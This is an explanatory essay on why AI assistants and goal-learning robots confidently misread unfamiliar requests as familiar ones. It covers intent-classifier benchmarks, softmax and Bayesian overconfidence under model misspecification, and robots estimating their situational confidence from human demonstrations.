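# How AI assistants misread unfamiliar requests as familiar ones

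## How assistants match a request to a goal, and what a fixed list leaves out

To act on a request in ordinary language, an AI assistant has to infer the user's goal. Sometimes it infers a goal the user does not have, which is a misreading. A bad phone line or a clumsy sentence can cause a misreading, and so can the assistant's design. If the user wants something the assistant has no way to represent, it picks the closest goal it can represent. This problem is easiest to see in an older design, still used by many companies, in which developers list in advance every goal the assistant can serve.

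### From an utterance to an action

Engineers call the entries on such a list intents. In Dialogflow, Google's toolkit for building assistants of this type, an intent has four parts, according to Google Cloud's *Intents*: example phrases users might type or say, an action to trigger, the parameters the action needs (such as a place, time or amount), and a response. A machine-learning model called the classifier also matches similar phrases to the intent, so the developer does not have to list every possible wording.

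When a message arrives, the classifier gives the candidate intents confidence scores between 0 and 1. According to Google Cloud's *Intent matching*, if the top score reaches a set threshold, the system matches the message to that intent and can run the intent's action. Otherwise, the message goes to a "fallback" intent, which typically replies with something like "I didn't get that. Can you say it again?"

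Bank of America's assistant Erica, launched in 2018, works along these lines. It handles more than 58 million interactions a month and has a library of more than 700 responses, according to Bank of America's *A Decade of AI Innovation* (2025). American Banker's *How Bank of America's Erica does the work of 11,000 people* gives the example of a customer who asks to send Jorge $20 from a checking account for last week's lunch. Erica matches the message to a payment through Zelle, a US money-transfer service, finds Jorge in the customer's contacts, fills in the amount and a memo line, and shows the customer the payment to confirm.

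Bank of America deliberately limits its assistant, Erica, to a closed list of banking intents. The bank's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, recalled in American Banker's *'The data has to be perfect'* that it had once tried putting Google search inside its app, where the question "What's my balance?" could bring up a picture of a scale or a yoga class. The list of intents fixed that problem. It had 200 to 250 intents at launch and has since grown to more than 700, according to CIO Dive. Moynihan expects free-form AI to replace Erica someday, but as of June 2026 the bank still preferred the constrained version for its accuracy.

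### A dinner bill and three intents

A much smaller banking assistant might have only three intents: "transfer money", "check balance" and "freeze card". A customer who paid for dinner last night asks it to split the bill among three friends, wanting each friend to pay back a share.

None of the three intents does this, because the assistant has no way to request money. But the message is about money and other people, so "transfer money" is clearly the closest. If its score clears the threshold, the assistant prepares to send money to the friends, which is the reverse of what the customer wants.

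Transferring money is a known goal for this assistant, which can represent the goal and was built to serve it. Splitting a bill is a novel goal. A request that matches none of a system's known goals is an out-of-scope request. Users will keep making such requests because most of them have only a rough idea of what an assistant can do.

A room-booking assistant with "I'd like to book a room" among its training phrases may mistake "I'd like to buy a book about rooms" for a booking request. Google Cloud's *Default intents* recommends adding the second sentence to the fallback intent as a negative example. This helps with requests for books about rooms, but it does nothing about confusions the developer has not anticipated, which are most of the problem.

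### The closed-world assumption

The dinner-bill error comes from what machine-learning researchers call the closed-world assumption. Shu, Xu and Liu (2017), in *DOC*, define it for text classifiers as the assumption that every class encountered in use has already appeared in training. For an assistant, this means assuming that every request belongs to one of the known goals.

Many classifiers are built on the assumption that every input belongs to a known class. Their last step, called softmax, converts raw scores into probabilities that add up to 1 across the known classes, which leaves no probability for "none of these". *Towards Robust Pattern Recognition* (2020) warns that such models make overconfident errors on inputs from new categories. Shu and colleagues instead gave each class its own yes-or-no score and cutoff, and rejected a document when every score fell below its cutoff. They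 tested this on newsgroup posts with only 5 of the 20 topics in the training data. Their method scored 82.3 out of 100 on a measure that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, compared with 35.7 for an earlier rejection method built on a softmax classifier.

Rodrigues and Vas (2026), in *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?*, divided 150 intents into two lists of 75, as if for two different apps, and trained a classifier called RoBERTa on only one list. It was right 96.8% of the time on that list but never on the other. It could output only the labels it had trained on and had no way to reject a request, so it assigned every request for the second app to an intent from the first. A language model that received the relevant list in its prompt scored about 94% on both. A language model can therefore switch to a new list easily, but this result doesn't show what happens to a request that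 is on no list.

### Four ways a request can end

An assistant can act on a request or abstain. Abstaining means not acting on it, whether by declining, by saying that the task is beyond the system, or by asking a question. That gives four outcomes:

- **Right action.** The customer asks to freeze a card and the assistant freezes it.
- **Wrong action.** The customer asks to split the dinner bill and the assistant sets up a transfer. Freezing a card when the customer wanted the balance belongs here too.
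- **Justified abstention.** The assistant replies that it cannot collect money from other people, or passes the customer to a member of staff.
- **Needless abstention.** The customer asks, clearly enough, to freeze a card and gets "I didn't get that."

When an assistant chooses from a fixed list of goals, it cannot act correctly on a request whose goal is not on the list. The best it can do is recognize that no listed goal fits and abstain. An assistant that never abstains gets every such request wrong.

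Quietly changing a request is not abstaining. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of how language models decline to answer, classifies ignoring or reframing a question as a failure to follow instructions. The transfer to the three friends is a wrong action, however cautiously the assistant words its reply.

An assistant can be right to abstain and still leave the customer stuck. *Chatbots in consumer finance*, a 2023 report by the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, describes "doom loops" in which a bank's chatbot repeats unhelpful answers and offers no route to a human. These loops often start when the customer's problem falls outside what the chatbot can do. Outcomes vary a good deal in severity, and a transfer to the wrong person is usually worse than a wasted message.

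### What the 2019 benchmark found

For a long time researchers could hardly measure any of this, because their test sets shared the closed-world assumption that every request had a correct intent. In *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*, Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019) built a dataset that also included requests with no correct intent. They paid crowd workers to write short requests in the style of real users. The dataset has 22,500 requests covering 150 intents, from banking to cooking, plus 1,200 out-of-scope requests that fit none of them, such as "How are my sports teams doing" and "create a contact labeled mom".

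Collecting the out-of-scope requests was laborious. Even with prompts designed to elicit them, only about 69% of what the workers wrote was out of scope, and experts who knew all 150 intents had to check. The out-of-scope requests resemble the in-scope ones in style and often in topic. Earlier tests mostly took their out-of-scope requests from other datasets or from a few held-out classes, which made them easier to distinguish from in-scope requests.

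Larson and colleagues then tested seven classifiers, including Google's Dialogflow. In one set-up they trained "out of scope" as a 151st intent, and in another they rejected any request whose top score fell below a threshold. They also varied the amount of training data. The classifiers picked the correct intent for 84.5% to 96.9% of in-scope requests. Their recall on out-of-scope requests, meaning the share they recognised as such, was under 50% in 41 of 49 results. BERT had the highest in-scope accuracy, at 96.9%, and recognised 40.3% of out-of-scope requests in the same condition. Dialogflow's in-scope accuracy was 91.7%, and its out-of-scope recall was 14.0%. The highest out-of-scope recall was 66.0%, from a classifier trained on 250 out-of-scope examples instead of the usual 100.

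Judged only by in-scope accuracy, these classifiers would have seemed nearly finished. Larson and colleagues reported recall because a missed out-of-scope request gives the user a completely wrong response. Rejecting a request the system could have served only leads to a fallback message that asks the user to try again or explains what the system covers.

That was 2019. Rodrigues and Vas ran the same test in 2026 with RoBERTa, a classifier of the same generation as BERT, and with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model from Anthropic. RoBERTa had trained on 15,000 in-scope requests and 250 out-of-scope ones. The language model saw no examples, only the names of the intents and permission to answer "out of scope". It recognised 85.6% of the out-of-scope requests, against 58.1% for RoBERTa. Converting the published rates into counts over the 5,500 test requests shows where the difference went:

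| Outcome | RoBERTa | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Right action | 4,320 | 4,014 |
| Wrong action on an in-scope request | about 170 | about 330 |
| Wrong action on an out-of-scope request | 419 | 144 |
| Justified abstention | 581 | 856 |
| Needless abstention | about 10 | about 160 |

The language model made about a third as many errors on out-of-scope requests, but it abstained needlessly much more often. It also confused in-scope intents more often, perhaps because it was given only their names. It still misread one out-of-scope request in seven, even though its instructions allowed "none of these" as an answer.

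How well these numbers predict a working assistant's performance depends on how often real users ask for something that isn't on the list. The benchmark does not measure that, because its builders chose the proportion themselves. *Agentic Clustering* (Löwe and Silcock, 2026) reports that 18.2% of the benchmark's test requests fit no intent. It reports 0.0% for Banking77, a widely used set of banking requests, so an assistant could get a perfect score on Banking77 and still send money to the three friends.

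### Ambiguous, underspecified and novel requests

The dinner-bill request is novel, meaning that it fits none of the goals the assistant knows, however clearly the customer phrases it. Unclear requests are a different problem, which the assistant can address by asking for more detail. "Can I send Ana $50?" is ambiguous because the customer may want to make the transfer or to know whether the balance covers it, and the assistant knows both goals. "Send money to Ana" is underspecified because the goal is plain but the amount is missing.

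Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, distinguish ambiguity from underspecification in much this way. An ambiguous request has several valid readings, each of which leads to a complete answer, while an underspecified one lacks information that the assistant needs in order to succeed. But *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) also applies "underspecified" to requests with several reasonable readings, and points out that the difficulty of knowing which one the user meant remains even when the assistant can carry out all of them.

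Novel requests are closest to what *ReIn* (Kim, Nam and colleagues, 2026) calls unsupported requests, which it sorts by what the system lacks. Splitting a bill is an unsupported action in a domain the bank's assistant otherwise covers. A transfer in a currency the bank does not handle has an unsupported parameter, and a request for a taxi belongs to an unsupported domain. The taxi request is probably the least dangerous of the three, since nothing on the assistant's list of goals looks much like it.

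The distinction matters because the remedies differ. One question can resolve an ambiguous request or fill the gap in an underspecified one. With a novel request, the natural question may make things worse. Suppose the assistant has already settled on "transfer money" and asks how much to send and to whom. The customer takes the question as a sign that the assistant has understood, and types "$40 each, Ana, Ben and Chloe". The assistant now has all the details it needs for a transfer, but a transfer is still the wrong goal. The dinner-bill request also lacks details, such as the total and whether the customer counts as a fourth diner, so the assistant can ask several reasonable questions without discovering its mistake. For unsupported requests, Kim and colleagues instead prescribe telling the user about the limit, suggesting what is available, and handing over to a human if the user persists.

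General-purpose assistants have no list of 700 intents. A language model can work out each friend's share of the bill and draft a polite message asking for it, although nobody wrote an intent for that. Removing the list may not remove the problem, though, because a language model also learned from a finite set of examples, in which some requests are far more common than others, and it acts through a finite set of tools. If its learned sense of what people usually want works like the list, it could misread a novel goal much as the bank's assistant does, and without a threshold or a fallback intent to catch the error. Two questions follow. The first is whether assistants meant to do what people want still mistake unfamiliar requests for familiar ones without a list, and the second is what they should do when the user's goal may be one they do not know.

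## Why a system can be confident when every goal it knows is wrong

The banking assistant that misreads a request about a dinner bill as a transfer may report 93% confidence that the customer wants to transfer money. The figure is calculated correctly, but it only compares "transfer money" with the other two goals on the assistant's list, "check balance" and "freeze card". It doesn't measure whether "transfer money" is close enough to what the customer wants.

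### Softmax measures the gaps between scores

The raw scores that softmax turns into probabilities can be any numbers, positive or negative. With three goals and scores s₁, s₂ and s₃, the probability of the first goal is

p₁ = exp(s₁) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + exp(s₃))

where exp(s) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power s. Suppose the dinner-bill message scores 4.0 for "transfer money", 1.0 for "check balance" and 0.5 for "freeze card". The three exponentials are about 54.6, 2.7 and 1.6, and they add up to about 59. Dividing each by the total gives roughly 93%, 5% and 3%.

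Subtracting 10 from every score changes them to −6, −9 and −9.5. Each exponential and their total shrink by the same factor, about 22,000, which cancels in the division and leaves the probabilities at 93%, 5% and 3%. Adding the same constant to every score never changes softmax probabilities, because they depend only on the gaps between scores.

The separate yes-or-no scores that Shu and colleagues gave each class do not have this property. A common formula for such a score, 1 / (1 + exp(−s)), turns a raw score of 4.0 into 98% and a raw score of −6 into 0.2%, so all the classes can score low at once.

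A threshold on softmax confidence still catches some unfamiliar requests. A message that resembles all three goals about equally gets about 33% for each and goes to the fallback intent. The dinner-bill message passes the threshold because it resembles one goal far more than the others. Raising the threshold to 95% would stop it, but would also stop every genuine transfer request with the same gaps between its scores.

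### The warning that Bayes' rule divides away

Other systems infer goals with Bayes' rule, a formula for revising probabilities given evidence. They start from a hypothesis space, the set of goals they can consider as explanations of what a person says or does. Each goal has a prior, its probability before the message arrives, and a likelihood, the probability that someone with that goal would send exactly this message. The system multiplies the two for each goal, then divides by the sum of these products across all the goals. The result is the goal's posterior, its probability given the message.

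Suppose the three banking goals have equal priors. The table compares a plain transfer request with the dinner-bill request, using made-up likelihoods.

| | Plain transfer request | Dinner-bill request |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood under "transfer money" | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1 million |
| Likelihood under "check balance" | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 million |
| Likelihood under "freeze card" | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 billion |
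| Total that Bayes' rule divides by | about 1 in 300 | about 1 in 3 million |
| Posterior for "transfer money" | 98.9% | 98.9% |

The dinner-bill request is 10,000 times less probable than the plain one under every goal on the list, so the posterior is identical. Only the total, called the normalising term, differs. It is the probability of the message under everything the system assumes about its users. A very low value suggests that those assumptions may be wrong, but dividing by the total removes this information from the posterior. Softmax loses the same information. If its scores are logarithms of prior times likelihood, making a message 10,000 times less probable under every goal subtracts about 9.2 from every score, which leaves the output unchanged.

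A low normalising term does not prove that a goal is missing from the list, because almost any particular sentence is improbable. A long, misspelled transfer request could easily have a lower normalising term than a short out-of-scope request. The term is informative only when compared with its values for ordinary requests.

Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, calls a model misspecified when no setting of its parameters matches the process that produced the data. For an assistant, this means the true goal is not among the goals it can infer. Jewson distinguishes this from having a bad prior, whose influence fades as data accumulate. More data generally does not fix misspecification.

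### How more evidence can make it worse

Suppose an assistant watches a person choose repeatedly between options A and B. It has two hypotheses: "prefers A", under which the person picks A 70% of the time, and "prefers B", under which the person picks A 20% of the time. Both are false, because the person has no preference and picks A half the time.

The standard measure of how false is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For each possible observation x, let p(x) be its true probability and q(x) its probability under the hypothesis. The divergence is

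D = Σ p(x) ln(p(x) / q(x))

where Σ means adding up over all the possible observations and ln is the natural logarithm. The divergence is zero if the hypothesis gets every probability right, and it grows as the predictions get worse. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

For "prefers A", the sum is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.7) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.3), or about 0.087 nats. For "prefers B", it is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.2) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.8), or about 0.223 nats. So "prefers A" is the closer of the two false hypotheses.

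Each choice the person makes shifts the odds between the two hypotheses. A pick of A adds ln(0.7/0.2), about 1.25, to the log-odds for "prefers A", and a pick of B subtracts about 0.98. Since the person picks each half the time, the average gain is 0.136 per choice, which is the difference between the two divergences. After 50 choices the expected log-odds are about 6.8, which means odds of about 900 to 1 for a false hypothesis. After 100 choices the odds would be about 800,000 to 1.

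Individual runs vary a lot around this average. After 50 choices, the assistant is more than 99% confident in "prefers A" in about 56% of runs, and in "prefers B" in about 6%. Both are false, so the assistant becomes almost certain of something false in well over half of runs.

This behaviour is general. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved that under certain conditions the posterior of an incorrect model ends up confined to a particular set of hypotheses. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extended the theory to very large hypothesis spaces. They showed that the posterior concentrates near the hypotheses with the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth, and they worked out how fast. After n observations, the posterior probability of a hypothesis whose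 divergence exceeds the minimum by d has fallen by a factor of about exp(nd) relative to that of the nearest hypothesis.

Several hypotheses can be equally close to the truth, in which case Berk's limiting set contains them all and the posterior may never settle among them. *The good, the bad, and the ugly* (Yang and Zhu, 2018) considers a fair coin and two hypotheses, one giving heads a 40% chance and the other 60%. The two are equally wrong, so a sensible posterior would stay near 50-50. But in about 73% of datasets of 1,000 tosses, one of them, determined by chance, gets a posterior above 99%. With a million tosses, this happens in over 99% of datasets.

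Yang and Zhu then changed the first hypothesis to 42%, making it slightly less wrong than its rival, so it must win given enough tosses. With 1,000 tosses, however, the more wrong hypothesis gets more than 99% of the probability in 14.8% of datasets, and the risk of this error stays above 1% until there are more than 11,000 tosses. In their words, the method "becomes overconfident before it becomes reliable". It matters that the two hypotheses err in opposite directions. When Yang and Zhu compared 40% with 42%, both too low, the better one dominated without this problem.

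Yang and Zhu were trying to explain a puzzle in evolutionary biology, where Bayesian methods routinely assign close to 100% probability to a family tree of species. Researchers have obtained conflicting trees from the same data by changing the assumed model of evolution, and at most one of those trees can be right. They suggest that comparing models that are all wrong may be a major cause of the spurious certainty.

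### What "nearest" does and does not promise

These theorems are less reassuring than they sound, even though they suggest that a system should at least find the best substitute when the true goal is missing.

The theorems concern many observations, but a customer usually asks once. A single dinner-bill message can produce 99% confidence through normalisation alone, without any concentration. Kleijn and van der Vaart also assume that the observations are independent and come from the same source, which isn't true of a conversation. The customer's reply of "$40 each, Ana, Ben and Chloe" looks like new evidence for a transfer, but the assistant's question strongly influenced it.

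When the list of hypotheses is short and the observations are independent, the law of large numbers is almost enough to show that probability concentrates on the nearest hypothesis. Large hypothesis spaces need further conditions. Kleijn and van der Vaart require the prior to put enough weight around the nearest hypothesis, and they limit the complexity of the space. *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) gives examples in which this prior weight is not enough by itself.

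Without such conditions, the posterior can fail to concentrate on even the least bad hypothesis. Grünwald and Langford, in *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification*, constructed a problem with one good classifier and infinitely many worse ones. However large the sample, some bad classifier is likely to have made no mistakes on it by chance, and the posterior gives that one more weight than the good classifier. If the good classifier errs 20% of the time, the Bayesian choice can err nearly 36% of the time, even with unlimited data. Their construction is artificial, and they point out that their theorem covers only one common way of applying Bayes' rule to classifiers.

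In a later and much more ordinary example, Grünwald and van Ommen (2014, *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*) fitted curves to data in which the right answer was a flat line at zero. About half of the points were scattered around the line and the rest lay exactly on it. The hypothesis space contained the flat line, and the only false assumption was that the noise was the same everywhere. Given 100 points and a choice of curves up to the 50th degree, standard Bayesian inference fitted a needlessly complicated curve that predicted badly. In their wider experiments, it chose ever more complex models as the sample grew. Strangely, the points that lay exactly on the right line caused the problem. Grünwald and van Ommen say further study is needed to find out whether the same happens with real-world data.

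Even a system that finds the nearest hypothesis may be no use to the person it serves. Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how well a hypothesis predicts what people say or do, not what happens when the system acts on it. "Transfer money" predicts many of the words in the dinner-bill message, such as the amount and the mention of friends. It gets the direction of payment wrong, but that may affect only a word or two. In the example of options A and B, an assistant that acts on its 900-to-1 conclusion and always serves A will be wrong half the time, the same error rate as if it had settled on "prefers B" and always served B.

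Gelman and Shalizi (2011), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, make the general point that the posterior tends to settle on the best attainable approximation to the data, but that approximation may be far off in the quantities a scientist cares about. They write that the effect can range "from non-existent to profound", depending on how the model is wrong.

### Checking from outside the posterior

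A defender of Bayesian inference could reply that the calculation is correct given its assumptions, and that the fault lies with whoever wrote the list. Gelman and Shalizi largely accept this, and conclude that someone has to test the assumptions by other means. An idealised Bayesian reasoner cannot do this itself, because it gives zero probability to all its hypotheses being false, and no evidence can raise a probability from zero. Gelman and Shalizi write that, for such a reasoner, the truth must be "always already partially believed before it can become known".

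They recommend comparing the model with the data directly, using a posterior predictive check. The analyst simulates new datasets from the fitted model and checks whether the real data resemble them. If they don't, something is wrong with the model, even if nobody has a better model to offer. Physicists were in this position around 1900, when several observations had already shown that something was wrong with Newtonian physics but relativity had not yet been invented.

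Such a check is easy to run on the record of 50 choices. If the person really picked A 70% of the time, the record would contain about 35 picks of A, and a count of 25 or fewer would turn up in only about one such record in 400. The 25 picks are therefore strong evidence against "prefers A", even though they put its odds over "prefers B" at 900 to 1. Those odds only compare the two hypotheses with each other, while the check compares "prefers A" with the data.

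Gelman and Shalizi give an example of this from their own field. A first model of American voting assumed that income had the same effect on voting in every state. They plotted the survey responses against the fitted curves and saw that this was false. When they fitted a model with a separate income effect for each state, they found that the gap between rich and poor voters was much wider in Mississippi than in Connecticut. They never calculated the probability that either model was true.

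Checks also have limits, because the analyst has to choose which feature of the data to compare, and a model can pass on one feature and fail on another. If a model expects random picks at 50% but the person strictly alternates between A and B, a check on how often the person picked A would miss the problem. Some statisticians argue that posterior predictive checks miss too many bad models. With enough data, however, every model fails some check, so it is more useful to ask whether the failure matters for the decision.

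An assistant could run a rough version by comparing each message's likelihood under the most probable goal with the likelihoods of past requests that really had that goal. One dinner-bill message provides far less evidence than 50 choices, and unusual wording would cause false alarms. Robots that learn from repeated human corrections have more evidence, and one method estimates whether any of the robot's hypotheses fits the person's behaviour.

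### What "none of these" would need

One fix is to add "none of these" to the list of hypotheses. Applying Bayes' rule then requires a prior and a likelihood for it, and both are hard to get.

The prior is the share of users who want something unlisted. A company could estimate it by reading a sample of its logs, although the share will change as users learn what the assistant can do. The likelihood is the probability that someone with an unlisted goal would send this exact message. It is much harder to estimate because it has to be averaged over goals that nobody has written down.

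Suppose "none of these" has a prior of 10% and the three banking goals share the rest equally. If the dinner-bill message has a likelihood of 1 in 100,000 under "none of these", the posterior for that option is about 77%. If the likelihood is 1 in 10 million, the posterior is about 3%. The decision therefore depends on a likelihood that the developer has more or less made up.

Training on examples of out-of-scope requests, as Larson and colleagues did, replaces the guess with data, but the data cover only the requests somebody thought to collect.

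Leaving the unknown out altogether can be worse. *Bayesians sometimes cannot ignore even very implausible theories* (Fitelson and Thomason, 2008) gives the example of an urn holding 10¹⁵ balls. Under theory A, which has a prior of about 50%, every ball is labeled "A" except one, which is labeled "Z". Theories B to Y are similar, each with its own letter and a single "Z". Under theory Z, every ball is labeled "Z", but the theory's prior is only about 1.5 in 100 million, which seems small enough to ignore. Then someone draws a "Z". Theory A stays at 50% if the calculation leaves out theory Z, but falls to about 3 in 100 million if the calculation includes it.

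Fitelson and Thomason conclude that we can safely ignore unlisted theories only if we are certain that none of them explains the evidence, or if at least one listed theory makes the evidence reasonably probable. The plain transfer request meets the second condition. Its likelihood is 1 in 100 under "transfer money", and adding "none of these" with a likelihood of 1 in 100,000 would take away only about 0.03% of the probability. The dinner-bill request meets neither condition. Gelman and Shalizi cite this result when they reject the idea that "none of these" is a small technical addition.

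They prefer to expand the model whenever a check exposes a failure, much as Bank of America has kept adding intents to Erica. Philosophers have also tried to formalise how a Bayesian should add hypotheses that nobody had thought of at the start. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (2021) shows that one such scheme, by Wenmackers and Romeijn, loses the usual guarantee of converging on the true hypothesis, and offers a version that keeps a form of it. All this works over months or years, and it helps later customers who want to split a bill only after somebody has noticed the first such request.

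### The present state of remedies

Jewson's review covers a new and fast-moving field. Most of the methods in it make the posterior more cautious or less sensitive to odd data. This is useful, but it only partly addresses the problem when the user's actual goal isn't among those the system knows.

The simplest method raises each likelihood to a power w below 1, called the learning rate, so that the evidence counts for less. With w = 0.5, the posterior for "transfer money" falls from 99% to about 88%, but the ranking of the goals stays the same. In the example of options A and B, the odds after 50 choices fall from 900:1 to about 30:1, but another 50 choices bring them back to 900:1, so a fixed learning rate only delays false certainty. Grünwald and van Ommen's version, SafeBayes, sets the rate from the data. It did much better than standard Bayes in their curve-fitting problem, where the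 flat line was among the candidates from the start.

Other methods replace the likelihood with a loss, which scores how badly a hypothesis does at whatever the analyst cares about, or replace Kullback-Leibler divergence with a measure that outliers affect less. In principle, a loss could count sending money in the wrong direction as a serious error. But someone has to specify the loss, and Jewson notes that its scale is arbitrary, so the resulting probabilities mean little until the analyst calibrates them. Sensitivity analysis, an older approach, repeats the inference with slightly different models to see whether the conclusion holds. Jewson reports that formal analyses of this kind are rare.

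*Predictively Oriented Posteriors* (McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more radical change. Its method looks for the mixture of hypotheses that best predicts the data, rather than the single best hypothesis, as standard Bayesian inference does. If one hypothesis is true, both methods converge on it. If none is, the new posterior generally stays spread across several hypotheses, however much data arrives. For the person with no preference, it would approach 60% for "prefers A" and 40% for "prefers B", because that mixture predicts A exactly half the time (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.5).

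A large difference between the two posteriors can be a sign that the model is wrong. *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent* (2025) tested this on estimates of how fast seismic waves travel underground. The two posteriors were almost identical when the sensors were where the model assumed, but differed substantially when the sensors were somewhere else.

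This test also needs many observations, because a mixture can beat the best single hypothesis only if different observations favour different hypotheses. With only one message, no mixture can beat the best-scoring goal. Adding more goals to the model makes misspecification less likely, but Jewson warns that it remains possible even with some very complex models.

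## Robots that learn goals from people and lack the right concept

A person who dislikes how a robot arm carries a cup of coffee can push the arm. Some robots treat the push as evidence about the person's goal and replan the rest of the motion accordingly. If the person cares about something the robot cannot represent, the robot may learn some other goal from the push. This is the same error as in the dinner-bill example, but it is easier to study in a robot because the experimenter can tell people what to want and choose which concepts the robot has.

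### How a robot reads a goal from a motion

The usual method describes a motion by a few numbers called features, and a goal by how much each feature matters. In the main experiments below there are three features: how fast the arm moves, how far the cup is from the table, and how far it intrudes into a zone around a laptop. The cost of a motion x is a weighted sum,

C(x) = θ₁Φ₁(x) + θ₂Φ₂(x) + θ₃Φ₃(x)

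where each Φ is the value of a feature, added up along the path, and each θ is its weight. Lower cost is better. Someone who cares only about the laptop has all their weight on the third feature. The hypothesis space is the set of possible weights. A person who wants the cup kept away from their own body has no place in it, because the robot has no feature for that distance.

People do not move robot arms perfectly, so the method assumes that they choose noisily good motions:

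P(x | θ, β) = exp(−β C(x)) / Σ exp(−β C(x′))

The sum runs over all alternative motions x′. The number β sets how reliably the person picks low-cost motions. At β = 0, every motion is equally likely. If two motions differ in cost by 1, the lower-cost one is 2.7 times as likely at β = 1 and about 22,000 times as likely at β = 10.

Designers normally fix β in advance, and the robot's posterior then only compares the goals with one another.

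### Inferring β along with the goal

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, proposed that the robot should estimate β as well. They first applied this to pushes, and extended it to full demonstrations in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020). The robot keeps a probability b for every combination of weights and β, and updates it after each demonstration:

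b′(θ, β) = P(x | θ, β) b(θ, β) / Σ P(x | θ′, β′) b(θ′, β′)

where the sum runs over all the combinations. With 19 sets of weights and nine values of β, from 0.01 to 100, that makes 171 probabilities.

A made-up example shows how this reveals a bad fit. Suppose only four motions are possible, and some goal assigns them penalties of 0, 1, 2 and 3.

| Probability of the motion | β = 0 | β = 1 | β = 3 |
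|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest motion (cost 0) | 25% | 64% | 95% |
| Third-cheapest motion (cost 2) | 25% | 9% | 0.2% |

If the person makes the cheapest motion, the highest β explains it best. If they make the third-cheapest, β = 0 does. When a motion is mediocre under every goal in the hypothesis space, β comes out low for all of them, and the robot can take this as a sign that it does not understand the person. Bobu and colleagues call β the robot's situational confidence. (Doubling all the weights and halving β would change nothing in the formula, so they fix the overall size of the weights to make values of β comparable.)

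Their rule raises a flag when, for every θ, the most probable value of β is below a threshold ε. The robot could then stop and ask what the person meant, or ignore the input.

This is a version of the "none of these" hypothesis that was so hard to supply for the banking assistant. At β = 0 every motion is equally likely whatever the goal, so "none of these" has a definite likelihood. Bobu and colleagues could not sum over all motions, so they used 1,500 sampled ones, which made the likelihood 1 in 1,500. The equivalent for a sentence is much less clear. Treating every string of words as equally likely would make almost any grammatical request look well explained by comparison.

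### What the robot learned from 12 people

For the demonstrations, Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to guide a seven-jointed arm that held a cup of coffee from a cupboard shelf to a table with a laptop on it. They told participants which goal to demonstrate, and afterwards ran the inference with the same three features each time.

When participants tried to keep the cup away from the laptop, something the robot had a feature for, 10 of the 12 demonstrations led to the right goal with high confidence. The other two came too close to the laptop. Pooling all 12 demonstrations still gave the right goal, but only with a β of about 1, compared with 100 for a good single demonstration.

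Participants then tried to keep the cup away from their own body to avoid spilling coffee on their clothes. None of the three features covers this. As intended, the robot gave roughly equal probability to all the goals and put most of the weight on the lowest values of β, both for a single demonstration and for all 12 together.

It failed when Bobu and colleagues changed the starting position. The instruction was the same, but from the new position some people's way of protecting their clothes also took the cup well clear of the laptop. "Avoid the laptop" predicted this motion well, so the robot inferred with high confidence that this was the person's goal, even though the match was a coincidence. A robot that acted on this inference would keep coffee off the person only when avoiding the laptop also happened to keep the cup away from them.

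Other participants in the same condition took the shortest path around their own body and ignored the laptop, and the robot's confidence was low for these demonstrations. When Bobu and colleagues pooled all 12 demonstrations, confidence stayed low, with the laptop goal slightly ahead of the rest. More evidence helped here, whereas in the example of options A and B it made a false conclusion nearly certain. The two cases differ because here β was free to fall and the demonstrations varied in ways that no listed goal could account for. If all 12 people had taken the detour around the laptop, pooling would presumably have strengthened the misreading. That matters for a household robot, which might learn from one or two people in a kitchen where the furniture rarely moves.

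A fourth condition produced something like the opposite error. Participants tried to keep the cup close to the table, a goal for which the robot did have a feature. Because the feature adds up the cup's distance from the table along the whole path, the best motion lowers the cup to table height at once and then slides it along. Most people lowered it gradually. Their motions therefore scored poorly under the formula, and a single demonstration did not clearly identify the goal, although all 12 together did. A low β can therefore mean that the robot has no feature for the goal, or that it has the feature but wrongly models how people pursue the goal. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish these cases.

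Deliberately changing the scene is one way to separate goals that happen to coincide. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) put a cup next to a laptop when the robot only needed to avoid the laptop. Dragging the robot's arm away from one object also moved it away from the other, and none of the four models they tested learned from these corrections that only the laptop mattered. They then kept the robot's motion fixed and moved the laptop. One model learned something close to the right preference, two marked too wide an area as off limits, and the fourth could not connect the preference to the laptop. Ngui and colleagues generated the examples themselves and have yet to run a user study. The model that came close also relied on object types and attributes they had entered by hand, so it could separate the laptop from the cup only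 because it already had both concepts.

### Pushes in the middle of a task

A push contains less information than a full demonstration, and the robot has to interpret it almost at once. For this case Bobu and colleagues estimate β from how efficient the push was. The robot works out how the push changed the features it knows about, then finds the smallest push that would have changed them by the same amount. In the 2020 version of the formula,

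β = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²))

where u is the actual push, u\* is the smallest equivalent one, k is the number of dimensions a push can have, and λ reflects how much people mind the effort.

Suppose the robot's only feature is height above the table, and someone pushes the arm 3 units down and half a unit sideways. The smallest push with the same effect on height is 3 units straight down. In two dimensions, with λ = 1, this gives β = 2 / (2 × 0.25) = 4. If the person instead pushes 3 units down and 4 sideways, the smallest equivalent push is the same, but β falls to 2 / (2 × 16), or about 0.06. Most of the effort went into sideways movement, which the robot has no feature for, so the person was probably not trying to change the height.

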